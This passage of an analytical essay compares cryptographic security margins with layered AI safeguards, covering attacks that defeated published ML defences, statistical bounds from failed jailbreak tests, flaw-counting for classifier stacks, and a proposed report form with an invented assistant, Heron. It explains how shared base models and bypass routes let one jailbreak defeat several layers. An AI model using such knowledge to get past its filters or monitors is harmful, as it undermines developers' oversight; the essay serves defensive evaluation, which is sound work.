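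TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) describes practical attacks on reduced versions of the ARADI cipher and on some signature schemes, and the recovery of 94 private keys from a public challenge. Neither these projects nor Meta's work on AEGIS-128L broke a mainstream standard or reached eight rounds of AES-128 under the usual assumptions.

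### The record of machine-learning defences

Defences for AI models have a much worse record. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods of detecting manipulated images. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven shared a weakness. Six of those failed completely and one partially. The other two involved training the classifier on manipulated images, and their developers claimed only partial protection.

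The 13 defences that Carlini and three colleagues defeated in 2020 are a more worrying case. The designers knew about the earlier failures and had tried to test against adaptive attackers, but their tests were too weak. Five years later, Nasr, Carlini and others had similar success against 12 defences for language models.

Differences in the attackers' skill can't explain the contrast with ciphers, because some of the same people attacked both. Wagner invented the boomerang attack on block ciphers before he worked on image classifiers. Nasr and Carlini defeated most of the 12 defences in 2025, and a year later, with Claude doing the cryptanalysis, they could report only a faster attack on seven-round AES.

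### Why the records differ

Age is part of the explanation. Attacks on Rijndael reached seven rounds within about two years of its publication in 1998, and nobody has since reached an eighth with a 128-bit key on the usual terms. Attacks on Skipjack also reached most of its rounds within a year of its publication. Most machine-learning defences are similarly new when somebody first attacks them seriously, and new cryptographic designs often fail too. Several cryptographers found weaknesses in Magenta, an entrant in the AES competition, at the conference where its designers presented it.

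Years of study do not always reveal a scheme's weaknesses. MISTY1 was about twenty years old when Todo attacked it, although its margin had been only one round. SIKE, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, reached the fourth round of a NIST competition before researchers broke it in 2022 with an hour of computation on a laptop.

A stable design also lets evidence accumulate. AES has not changed since 2001, so a failed attempt to break it in 2005 is still evidence about the cipher people use today. A company may retrain its model or replace a filter several times a year, and each change makes earlier tests less relevant. Frequent changes help the company block known jailbreaks, but they leave it with a shorter record for its current system.

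The comparison is also unfair to AI defences because AES and ChaCha are ciphers that have survived selection. NIST accepted 15 candidates for the AES competition and chose one. Cryptography looks weaker when judged by a less selective sample such as CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. Bruce Schneier's post *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes its results for five AI models. Among schemes with no known practical break, the models broke between six and 12 at full strength. One was SpoC, an authenticated encryption design whose entire 128-bit key can be recovered with only two queries.

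Selection may also exaggerate the failures of AI defences, since the researchers chose the 13 defences of 2020 as useful teaching examples. But the 2018 study took every defence of a certain type from one conference, and seven of the nine still failed, so selection explains only part of the difference.

The precise definition of a break is probably the most important reason. Because academic attacks count as breaks, analysts can publish one that takes 2^117 operations, and others can improve it step by step. Users of a seven-round AES would have had 18 years of warnings as the number of operations needed fell from 2^117 to about 2^90, and they would still have been safe.

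Few published attacks on AI defences are better than guessing in theory but impossible to run. Most researchers report the share of attempts that succeeded, so the reported success rate against a defence can rise from nearly 0% to over 90% in a single paper, without earlier warning. A few instead measure attacker effort, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours. If testers repeated such measurements on an unchanged system, a steady fall in the effort needed would give its developer some of the warning that cryptographers get.

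A layer margin has no comparable history yet. To build one, a developer could keep an unchanged copy of a stack, record how many layers hold against the attacks known in 2026, and test the copy against each new method. If the copy lost only one layer in five years, the developer would have some reason to trust the margin of a similar stack. If the first new method defeated every layer, the original count would have been useless for predicting resistance to new attacks, even if it was accurate when measured.

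## Setting a bound on attacks never seen

Building such a record would take years, but a developer has to decide now whether to release a system. The developer therefore needs another basis for any claim about unknown attack methods: a proof that a whole class of attacks must fail, statistics on attacks that did fail, a count of the separate flaws an attacker would need, or a deliberately generous reserve. Each involves assumptions about attacks nobody has seen. Cipher designers can defend these assumptions better than AI developers can, though not completely.

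### Proofs about a class of attacks

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they belong to the class it describes. For example, the minimum of 25 active S-boxes holds for every four-round differential trail of AES, including those no analyst has examined. But Kara's *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard* points out that earlier proofs for AES dealt only with differential and linear attacks, and that the consensus on its security comes from decades of attacks on reduced versions.

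Kara adds a proof about two types of attack that use impossible differentials, the technique that reached 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds. Attacks of the first type need at least 2^66 chosen plaintexts against AES if they use a conventional impossible differential, and attacks of the second type need at least 2^88 steps of computation. These limits also hold for attacks of either type that nobody has found yet.

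Other researchers define the class of attacks by t, the number of texts the attacker compares. The researcher encrypts any t different plaintexts under one random key and compares the ciphertexts with t different blocks drawn at random. ε is the largest difference that any test, even with unlimited computing power, can achieve between how often it flags the ciphertexts and how often it flags the random blocks. If ε is tiny, the cipher is close to t-wise independent, or pairwise independent when t is 2.

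In *Layout Graphs, Random Walks and the t-wise Independence of SPN Block Ciphers*, Liu, Tessaro and colleagues (2024) call t-wise independence a "catch-all" property because it prevents every statistical attack that uses t inputs. Pairwise independence is enough to stop ordinary differential and linear attacks.

Proofs for AES used to need an absurd number of rounds. A 2021 result required more than 9,000 to bring ε down to 2^-128. Liu and colleagues needed 192 rounds of a variant without most of the mixing steps, and Dinur (2025), in *New Techniques for Analyzing Differentials with Application to AES*, needed 40 rounds of AES. Beyne, Leander and Schütt (2025), in *Pairwise independence of AES-like block ciphers*, give a limit for 4r + 4 rounds:

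ε ≤ 2^14 × 2^(-40r)

| Rounds | r | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2^-26 |
| 12 | 2 | 2^-66 |
| 16 | 3 | 2^-106 |
| 20 | 4 | 2^-146 |

Twenty rounds are therefore enough to reach 2^-128, but AES-128 has only ten. For ten rounds the formula guarantees only the eight-round figure of 2^-26, or one part in 67 million. An attacker with very many pairs might still detect a difference that small. The high round counts may reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than any weakness in AES. With secret, random S-boxes in place of the public one, Liu and colleagues needed only seven rounds to reach 2^-128.

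An ideal cipher turns a given input difference into a given output difference with a probability of about 2^-128. Dinur also proves that every differential over eight rounds of AES has a probability within about 2% of that figure. This largely settles whether many improbable trails could add up to a probable differential, which Daemen and Rijmen left open in 2001. Over eight rounds they don't, at least when averaged over all keys. Aumasson cited a proof of this kind in support of his proposal to cut AES-128 to nine rounds.

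All these proofs assume that each round has its own independent key. Real AES-128 derives its round keys from a single 128-bit key, so it can turn a given pair of plaintexts into at most 2^128 of the roughly 2^256 possible pairs of ciphertexts. A test with unlimited computing power could detect this by trying every key, so ε is almost 1 for the real cipher. The proofs therefore describe an idealised AES, and their relevance to the real one depends on the key schedule having no weakness that an attacker could exploit with less effort than trying every key.

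Even with independent round keys, such a proof can cover only a small number of texts at a time. Ten-round AES uses eleven 128-bit round keys, or 1,408 bits in total, while t ciphertexts have about 2^(128t) possible values, so the cipher can come close to t-wise independence only for t up to 11. A proof about pairs would not have ruled out the designers' six-round attack or the early form of the seven-round attack, because both compare 256 texts. COCONUT98 also had a proof about pairs, and the boomerang attack, which compares four texts, broke the cipher.

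A conjecture might extend such proofs to unknown attacks. According to *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025), all known efficient attacks on block ciphers fail once a cipher is close enough to 4-wise independent. Researchers have conjectured that any cipher built from many small reversible steps is secure against every efficient attack if it is close enough to 4-wise independent. If they are right, a proof about four texts would rule out efficient attacks that nobody has invented. But the main evidence for the conjecture is that no known attack contradicts it, so for now it depends on past failures to break ciphers, just as the round margin does.

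### Certificates for filters

Some AI classifiers come with a similar guarantee, called certified robustness. For an image classifier, the guarantee might be that no change smaller than a given size can alter the label it assigns to a picture. The proof covers every change below that size, including those nobody has thought of.

A text filter can offer a certificate too. In a method known as erase-and-check, the filter examines the prompt and every version of it with up to d words removed, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. Suppose an attacker adds at most d words to a request that the filter would have blocked. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the filter is certain to block the longer one as well. For a 20-word prompt and d = 3, the filter has to check

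1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351

versions. The number grows quickly with d, and so does the risk that some fragment of a harmless prompt looks harmful.

The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages. It also applies only to harmful requests that the filter recognises in their plain form, so if the filter recognises 90% of them, the certificate applies to that 90%. Pairwise independence covers a class of attacks that researchers have studied for decades, whereas adding up to three words is a small part of what attackers do to prompts.

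No certificate could cover every prompt for every model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses a specially constructed model, so it doesn't show how much effort it takes to get past a real model's filter.

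In May 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a broader proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't include a method for finding a prompt that gets past a given set of guardrails.

A full key search works against every block cipher, so the existence of a successful attack would not by itself alarm a cryptographer. For AES-128, that search takes 2^128 operations. AI safeguards have no comparable figure, and neither theorem provides one. Vassilev accepts that the realistic goal is economic, and that developers should search constantly for new exploits and fix them until finding another costs more than attackers can afford.

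### What a run of failed attacks shows

If each attempt on a system succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all n attempts fail, the statistical rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the success rate. After 3,000 failed attempts, a developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is at most 0.1%.

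The bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those 3,000. Suppose the 3,000 all used known techniques, and 1% of later attempts use a new one that always works. The overall success rate could then be about 1.1%, eleven times the bound. An attacker who knows the new technique has no reason to use anything else, so that attacker would succeed every time.

To learn about new methods, a developer would have to sample methods instead of prompts. Suppose 20 teams work separately, each invents its own attack, and all of them fail. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 14% on the chance that the next team of this kind succeeds. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the next ten teams succeeds would be 78%. The teams may have tried 3,000 prompts in total, but prompts based on the same idea tend to fail for the same reason, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than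 to 3,000.

Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to show that aircraft systems were safe. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

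They calculated what a tester can conclude from a period of failure-free operation. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. If we count attempts instead of hours, the 3,000 failed attacks in the earlier example leave a 50% chance that at least one of the next 3,000 will succeed, even if they are of the same kind.

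A tester who already has good reason to trust the system can conclude more, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. Users of AES are in a similar position, but their earlier trust has some basis in a well-understood design and 25 years of attacks on it, while a developer with a new stack of safeguards has much less basis for trust.

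A good record with previous products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and there was no reason to expect this beforehand, the expected probability of success next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

A company that had released five models without a serious jailbreak could put the chance that a sixth would also avoid one at 6/7, or 86%. Even this figure assumes that the sixth model is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

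Finding and fixing faults also gives diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 hours after the 40th failure and 1,054 hours after the 130th. It rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers usually find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair removes less of the risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

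Jailbreaks that ordinary users find by accident may follow this pattern, and a developer who fixes them will see fewer reports. But someone who searches deliberately can reach a fault that ordinary use would expose once in 5,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Similarly, an AI developer who retrains a classifier to block one jailbreak can't keep all the confidence gained from earlier tests.

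Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheaper computing had made far more extensive testing possible, but testers then had to worry more about whether their equipment judged the results correctly. AI testers have this problem with automated graders. If a grader randomly overlooks a fifth of successful attacks, 3,000 attempts that all appear to fail support a bound of 0.125% on the success rate instead of 0.1%. If it always overlooks one kind of successful attack, no number of attempts can bound the success rate for that kind.

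Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that the lowest failure probability testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Their first paper had commonly been miscited as setting a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports a similar caution in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of systems but notes that ultra-high reliability will be very difficult to show this way.

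### Estimating what testers have missed

The failures that testers do find can give some idea of how many remain. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once / all events so far

Suppose testers report 100 successful jailbreaks, and a developer sorts them into 30 techniques, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next successful jailbreak uses an unfamiliar technique is then about 12 out of 100, or 12%. If every technique had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero. Techniques seen once are a good guide to those not yet seen, because both tend to be rare.

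Two separate teams offer another estimate, which biologists use to count animals. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it has also found half of all weaknesses, there are

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

in total. The teams have found 25 different ones, so five remain. The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. In practice, both teams will probably find the easy ones. This increases the overlap and makes the number of remaining weaknesses look too small.

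A developer can also extrapolate from near misses. Suppose a classifier scores every reply for danger, and a score of 5 is a real failure. If one reply in 100 reaches 2, one in 1,000 reaches 3 and one in 10,000 reaches 4, the developer might forecast one failure in 100,000 replies. This forecast takes much less testing than waiting for an actual failure, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data.

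All three estimates concern rare results of the testers' current search, so they are useful for deciding whether to continue it. A method that no tester could have found does not affect the number of techniques seen once, the overlap between teams or the near misses. Sorting jailbreaks into techniques also takes judgement, and a developer who uses broad categories will count fewer techniques that occur only once.

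### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs

Computer security has a metric that avoids estimating the chance of any particular unknown flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that attackers can exploit before defenders know about it. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, assume that nobody can measure which unknown flaws are likely, and count how many different ones an attacker would need to reach a valuable target. Their metric is

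k = the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws on any route to the target

An attacker can use known flaws freely, so they add nothing to k. Two steps that exploit the same unknown flaw count once.

In their introductory example, an attacker on the internet wants full control of an inner computer. A firewall blocks direct access, but the attacker can reach an outer computer that can connect to the inner one. Both run the same remote-login program. A single unknown flaw in that program would let the attacker into the outer computer and then the inner one, so k is 1. If the outer computer accepts logins only from approved addresses, the attacker needs at least two different flaws, so k rises to 2. A scan for known flaws would rate the two arrangements as equally secure.

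The same count can be applied to a small AI stack. Suppose an input classifier checks the request, the main model may refuse it, and an output classifier checks the answer. Both classifiers are built from the same base model, so a careful analyst assumes that a single flaw could defeat both.

| Situation | What the attacker needs | k |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated layers | A separate flaw for each layer | 3 |
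| The classifiers share a base model | One flaw for both classifiers and one for the main model | 2 |
| The same, with a known jailbreak for the main model | One flaw for both classifiers | 1 |
| The classifiers share a base model, but an older version of the product runs without them | One flaw for the main model | 1 |
| All three layers share a base model | One flaw | 1 |

The older version of the product matters because k depends on the easiest route. A developer may have built three good layers and still have k = 1 if some users can reach the model by a route that skips two of them.

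The metric resembles the layer margin, but it is stricter about known attacks. If two known attacks each defeat three layers of a five-layer stack, and together they defeat all five, the layer margin is still two, but k is 0 in Wang and colleagues' model because the attacker may use both. That assumption suits a network, where an intruder can break into one computer and then attack the next. It may be too pessimistic for a chatbot, where a single text usually has to get past every layer and two jailbreaks may not work together.

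Replacing identical components with different ones doesn't always raise k. In one of their networks, any one of three web servers gives access to the target, so running different software on each leaves k unchanged. Adding a backup server can even lower k. For one target with k = 2, they considered three places for a backup. One left k at 2, another raised it to 3, and the third lowered it to 1 by opening an easier route. An AI developer who adds a component should therefore check whether it creates a new way to reach the model.

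Finding the exact value of k for a large network can take an impractical amount of computation, but checking whether it is at least 2 or 3 is much easier. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method needs a complete map of the possible attack routes. For a stack of three layers, the computation is trivial, but the map is harder to complete because an unknown method may use a route that isn't on it.

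The count also treats all flaws as equally hard to find. Suppose one stack has k = 3, and attackers have a 50% chance of finding each flaw within a year. If the discoveries are independent, attackers have a 12.5% chance of finding all three. A stack with k = 1 would be safer if its only flaw had a 2% chance of being found in that time. Wang and colleagues intended k for ranking arrangements of a network, not for calculating the probability of an attack, but this example shows that even the ranking can be wrong when the parts differ greatly in quality.

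The assumption that flaws are separate is more doubtful still. Correlated failures between known layers already weaken a stack, and an unknown method might defeat all the layers for one common reason. Let c be the chance that such a method appears within a year, and p the chance that attackers find any one separate flaw. The chance of a successful attack is then

c + (1 − c) × p^k

With p = 10%, the results are:

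| k | No common method (c = 0) | 5% chance of a common method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

The second layer is well worth having in both cases, but if a common method might be found, the third and fourth add almost no protection. The developer would do better to reduce c, perhaps by adding a layer that doesn't use a language model.

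Nobody knows the value of c for AI safeguards. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that different versions of a program used together are more reliable than a single version. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a low rate of shared failures in earlier projects doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next.

Even if the flaws are separate, a determined attacker may have several. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four different zero-day attacks to spread. An attacker with the right four flaws could have broken a system with k = 4.

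### Reserves and probabilities

Engineers have traditionally allowed for dangers they can't foresee by making a structure stronger than their calculations require. A beam that has to carry 10 tonnes may be designed to carry 20, which gives it a safety factor of 2. Cryptographers borrowed the term for R/r, the ratio of total rounds to broken rounds. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* describes safety factors as simple decision rules, like a driver's habit of staying three seconds behind the car in front. Toxicologists also use them, dividing a dose by a fixed number to allow for gaps in the data.

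In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) examine whether engineers should replace these rules with probabilistic risk assessment, as they increasingly do. In this approach, an engineer estimates how likely each failure is and how much harm it would cause. Doorn and Hansson conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability.

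*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) explains why engineers keep reserves by distinguishing risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. If engineers knew the probability of every load, they could calculate exactly how strong to make a beam. They add a reserve partly because the calculation may have left something out. An unknown attack method is also a danger that a calculation can leave out.

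In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini disagree with engineers who refuse to attach probabilities to design faults. They argue that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that people who recommend different safety practices need probabilities to settle which practice gives better assurance. If the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system before its release, they regard this as a benefit of the method. They would also include doubts about the assumptions in the calculation.

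Including those doubts makes a large difference to the rule of three. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that real attacks will resemble the 3,000 failed ones, in which case at most 0.1% of them succeed. In the remaining 10% of cases an attacker has an unknown method that always works. The overall chance of success is then at most

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10.1%

Ten times as many tests would reduce this only to about 10.0%. Nearly all the risk comes from the developer's doubt about the assumption, which more tests of the same kind cannot reduce. Doorn and Hansson could reply, correctly, that the 10% is only a guess. But the calculation still gives the developer a reason to spend the next month on new kinds of attack instead of another 27,000 familiar ones.

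Structural engineers combine the two views in practice. Vrouwenvelder writes in *Reliability based structural design* that a Bayesian calculation should in principle be able to handle all the uncertainties, yet engineers still use other safety concepts, such as designing for robustness.

A safety margin protects against unknown causes only if their effects can be measured on the same scale as the margin. A beam that needs to carry ten tonnes but can carry twenty has room for an unexpected ten, whether from snow, machinery or a crowd. Spare rounds give a cipher similar protection. A new method that breaks one or two more rounds of AES-128 than existing attacks will still fail against all ten, whatever mathematics it uses. But spare rounds don't protect against a method like the slide attack, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

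Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that software could have a reserve of this kind. Over-engineering works when a system behaves continuously and engineers can identify the stress that might break it. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much of any one stress. A prompt that gets past a filter doesn't necessarily put more load on it than one the filter blocks, so an unbroken layer may not provide any reserve against a new prompt.

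Attacker effort is probably the nearest equivalent to a load. A developer who expects attackers to spend up to 100 hours could require the system to withstand expert testers for 300, giving a safety factor of 3. This would cover attackers who are more patient or somewhat more skilful than expected, but not an automated method that finds in minutes what used to take days. Nobody has enough experience with AI safeguards to say how large a factor would cover that. The best attack on seven-round AES became at least 60 million times faster in 18 years. Users were safe because the cipher had three further rounds, although nobody had chosen a safety factor that large.

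A generous safety factor can also distract from a more serious danger. Thorburn and MacArthur complained in 1993 that engineers' preoccupation with safety factors hid the real risk of structural failure, which was gross errors in design or construction. Doubling a cipher's rounds doesn't protect someone whose software leaks the key, and three spare layers of AI defence don't help if a configuration error lets traffic bypass them all.

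Möller and Hansson sort 24 principles of safety engineering into four categories: reserves, inherently safe design, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Safe failure is especially useful against unknown methods, because a developer can limit the damage without predicting the attack. For example, if every account has to pass a review after 20 sensitive answers, an attacker with a perfect jailbreak still gets at most 20 per account before a review. Developers shouldn't use such limits as an excuse for weaker filters, or filters as an excuse for weaker limits. *Safe Design* draws this lesson from the *Titanic*, whose watertight compartments were no reason to carry fewer lifeboats.

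## Writing a margin statement and checking one

After counting the layers, testing them and allowing for unknown methods, a developer still has to report the results in a form that outsiders can judge. A reader who sees only "Known attacks defeat 2 of 5 layers" can't tell how hard the testers tried or whether the three remaining layers would fail together. A statement of about a page can supply that information.

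### Ten fields

1. Harm and attacker: what the stack should prevent, what counts as a successful attack, and the attacker's skill, time, access and knowledge of the design.
2. Layers: each layer that counts, and the rule for counting.
3. Tests: the combinations of layers that testers attacked, and the most layers that any one attack defeated.
4. Residual: the attack success rate against the whole stack, with its interval.
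5. Testers' effort: the people, hours and requests involved, and what the testers could see.
6. Attacker's effort: the work needed to find the best attack and to use it again.
7. Shared parts: any base model, training data or software that several layers have in common.
8. Unknown methods: the allowance for them, and whether it is a proof, an estimate or a judgement.
9. False refusals: the share of harmless requests that the whole stack refuses, and what kind of requests they were.
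10. Date: when the tests took place, and which events require new ones.

The developer should fill in the first field before testing starts, because people disagree afterwards about what counts as a break. Soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. An outsider can settle such a dispute only if the company wrote down its definition beforehand.

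For the residual, suppose s of n harmful requests succeed, and let p = s/n and z = 1.96. A suitable 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This is the Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use for their counts of universal jailbreaks. It has some width even when no attack succeeds, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width. Like the rule of three, it covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

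### An invented example

Heron is an invented chat assistant with five safeguards: a rule filter, refusal training, an input classifier, an output classifier and account monitoring. All the figures in its statement are invented too.

| Field | Entry for Heron (invented) |
|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | Working code for breaking into other people's computers. One skilled programmer with ordinary paid accounts and 100 hours, who knows the design. |
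| Layers | Three: the rule filter, the refusal training and the two classifiers, which count as one because they share a base model. Account monitoring acts a day later, so it doesn't count. |
| Tests | All eight combinations of the three layers, including none. A layer is defeated if more than 10% of requests get past it alone. The best attack defeats the rule filter (88%) and the refusal training (41%), but not the classifiers (6%). A second attack defeats only the classifiers (15%). Margin: one layer of three. |
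| Residual | 12 of 300 requests, or 4.0% (interval 2.3% to 6.9%) |
| Testers' effort | Five separate teams with 48 expert hours each. They had the full design and saw every layer's verdict. |
| Attacker's effort | 31 expert hours to the first success, then about two hours for each further one. Monitoring flags an account after about 12 hours of such work. |
| Shared parts | The classifiers' base model. The main model also wrote some of their training data. |
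| Unknown methods | No proof. Estimate: no team found a method that works on most requests, so the chance that the next team finds one is at most 45%. Judgement: a 10% chance that a method defeating all three layers appears within a year. |
| False refusals | 46 of 1,000 harmless security requests, or 4.6% (interval 3.5% to 6.1%) |
| Date | 28 November 2026. New tests after any change to the model, the filters, their thresholds or the usage rules, after any new public attack that works, and in any case after six months. |

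The bare claim "known attacks defeat 2 of 5 layers" is true of Heron, but it would mislead a reader who treated layers like cipher rounds. That reader would credit the system with three spare layers, or a margin of 60%, although two of the three are classifiers with a common base model and the third reacts the next day. The margin statement gives a margin of one layer, and that layer lets 6% of requests through by itself. Together, known attacks also defeat all three layers, so an attacker who combined two of those attacks might not need an unknown flaw.

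Heron also fails its own requirement to withstand a programmer who has 100 hours, because the testers needed only 31. Monitoring would have flagged two accounts by then, so the attacker would succeed on the third. Heron may be weaker than the tests showed, because each team had less than half the time that the developer allowed the attacker. Readers could not learn any of this from the bare claim.

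### What developers report now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives many of these entries for cybersecurity. The layers are again a probe followed by a stronger classifier. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that these layers flag, so a "successful attack" has to mean one that gets more help than Opus 4.8 would give. Anthropic had also published a list of the harms that the classifiers in Fable 5 were and were not meant to stop.

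The card gives the most detail on the testers' effort. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers obtained an exploit by combining material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. Giving a less capable model the same tasks on its own would test this.

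Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. The Wilson interval for its success rate on the harmful questions runs from 0 to 3.7%. Neither company's result is enough to calculate a layer margin, because Anthropic doesn't report each layer's verdicts.

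The card does include one clear test of a single layer, although it covers harmful requests in general. When Anthropic added the instructions it uses on its own website, the share of prompts to which Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, and the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic measured all these rates without the probes and monitoring that it uses in production, so 0.34% is not the false-refusal rate of the whole stack. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's full cybersecurity safeguards block less defensive work than those of Fable 5 but more than those of Claude Opus 5.

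For unknown methods, Anthropic gives a judgement without a number. It doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, and it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's proposed severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lacked, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack and is easy to find. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 has a wider "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers block borderline requests when in doubt. This kind of margin can be wide even if a single attack defeats every layer.

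OpenAI names three groups of layers for Astra: trained refusals, classifiers, and detection that works after the conversation. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreaks describes only the model's own refusals. The classifiers might catch all of the remaining 8.5% or none of it, so nobody can calculate from this figure what share gets past all the layers. The 95% confidence interval depends on the number of requests. It runs from 86.8% to 94.6% if OpenAI used 200, and from 90.2% to 92.6% if it used 2,000. OpenAI retests old jailbreaks and also runs new rounds of automated attacks. It reports on both sides of the trade-off, saying that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

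Outsiders can fill in some fields without the developer's help. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, across all five areas of harm. They also state the date, the harms and the limits of their search. But only the developer can list the layers and the parts they share.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then argues that the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute's list of safeguards includes measures that keep attackers from getting an account and measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time. It accepts tests of single components as well as of the whole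 system, and it wants third parties to collect the evidence or assess it. These steps cover most of the form, but the outline doesn't include a count of layers, a list of shared parts or a false-refusal rate.

The UK AI Security Institute has also published an example safety case, a structured argument that safeguards are good enough for release. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that linking test results to such decisions remains a challenge. In October 2026 the institute set out how it would work with industry on technical best practice, which could include a common form for reporting tests.

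### How a statement goes wrong

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| A layer never fires | The results stay the same when a dummy that allows everything takes its place |
| The testers had too little time | They were still finding new attacks when they stopped, or had less time than the attacker in the first field |
| The testers used only fixed prompts | Nobody changed an attack after seeing it fail |
| The figure is out of date | The model, a filter, a threshold or the usage rules changed after the test |
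| A new layer shares a weakness with an old one | The layer count rose but the residual didn't fall |
| The definition of harm changed | The number of breaks fell although the model gives the same answers |
| The false-refusal rate is for the wrong thing | It comes from the model alone, or from harmless requests unlike those the filters examine |

A layer may rarely fire because its developer wanted to avoid blocking ordinary users. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of four of their seven safeguards so that each blocked 1% of 805 everyday instructions. None of the four made a detectable difference to the paper's main attack. The 1% rate did not hold for other harmless texts, and one probe distinguished two harmless collections from each other better than it detected harm. A developer therefore has to measure false refusals on the kinds of requests real users send.

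Total testing hours are a poor guide to whether testers had enough time. If Heron's testers had found ten of their 12 successes in the first quarter of the period, more time would probably have added few. If they had found ten in the last quarter, the residual would mainly reflect when the budget ran out. The developer can show how the successes were spread by publishing the number found after each tenth of the testing time.

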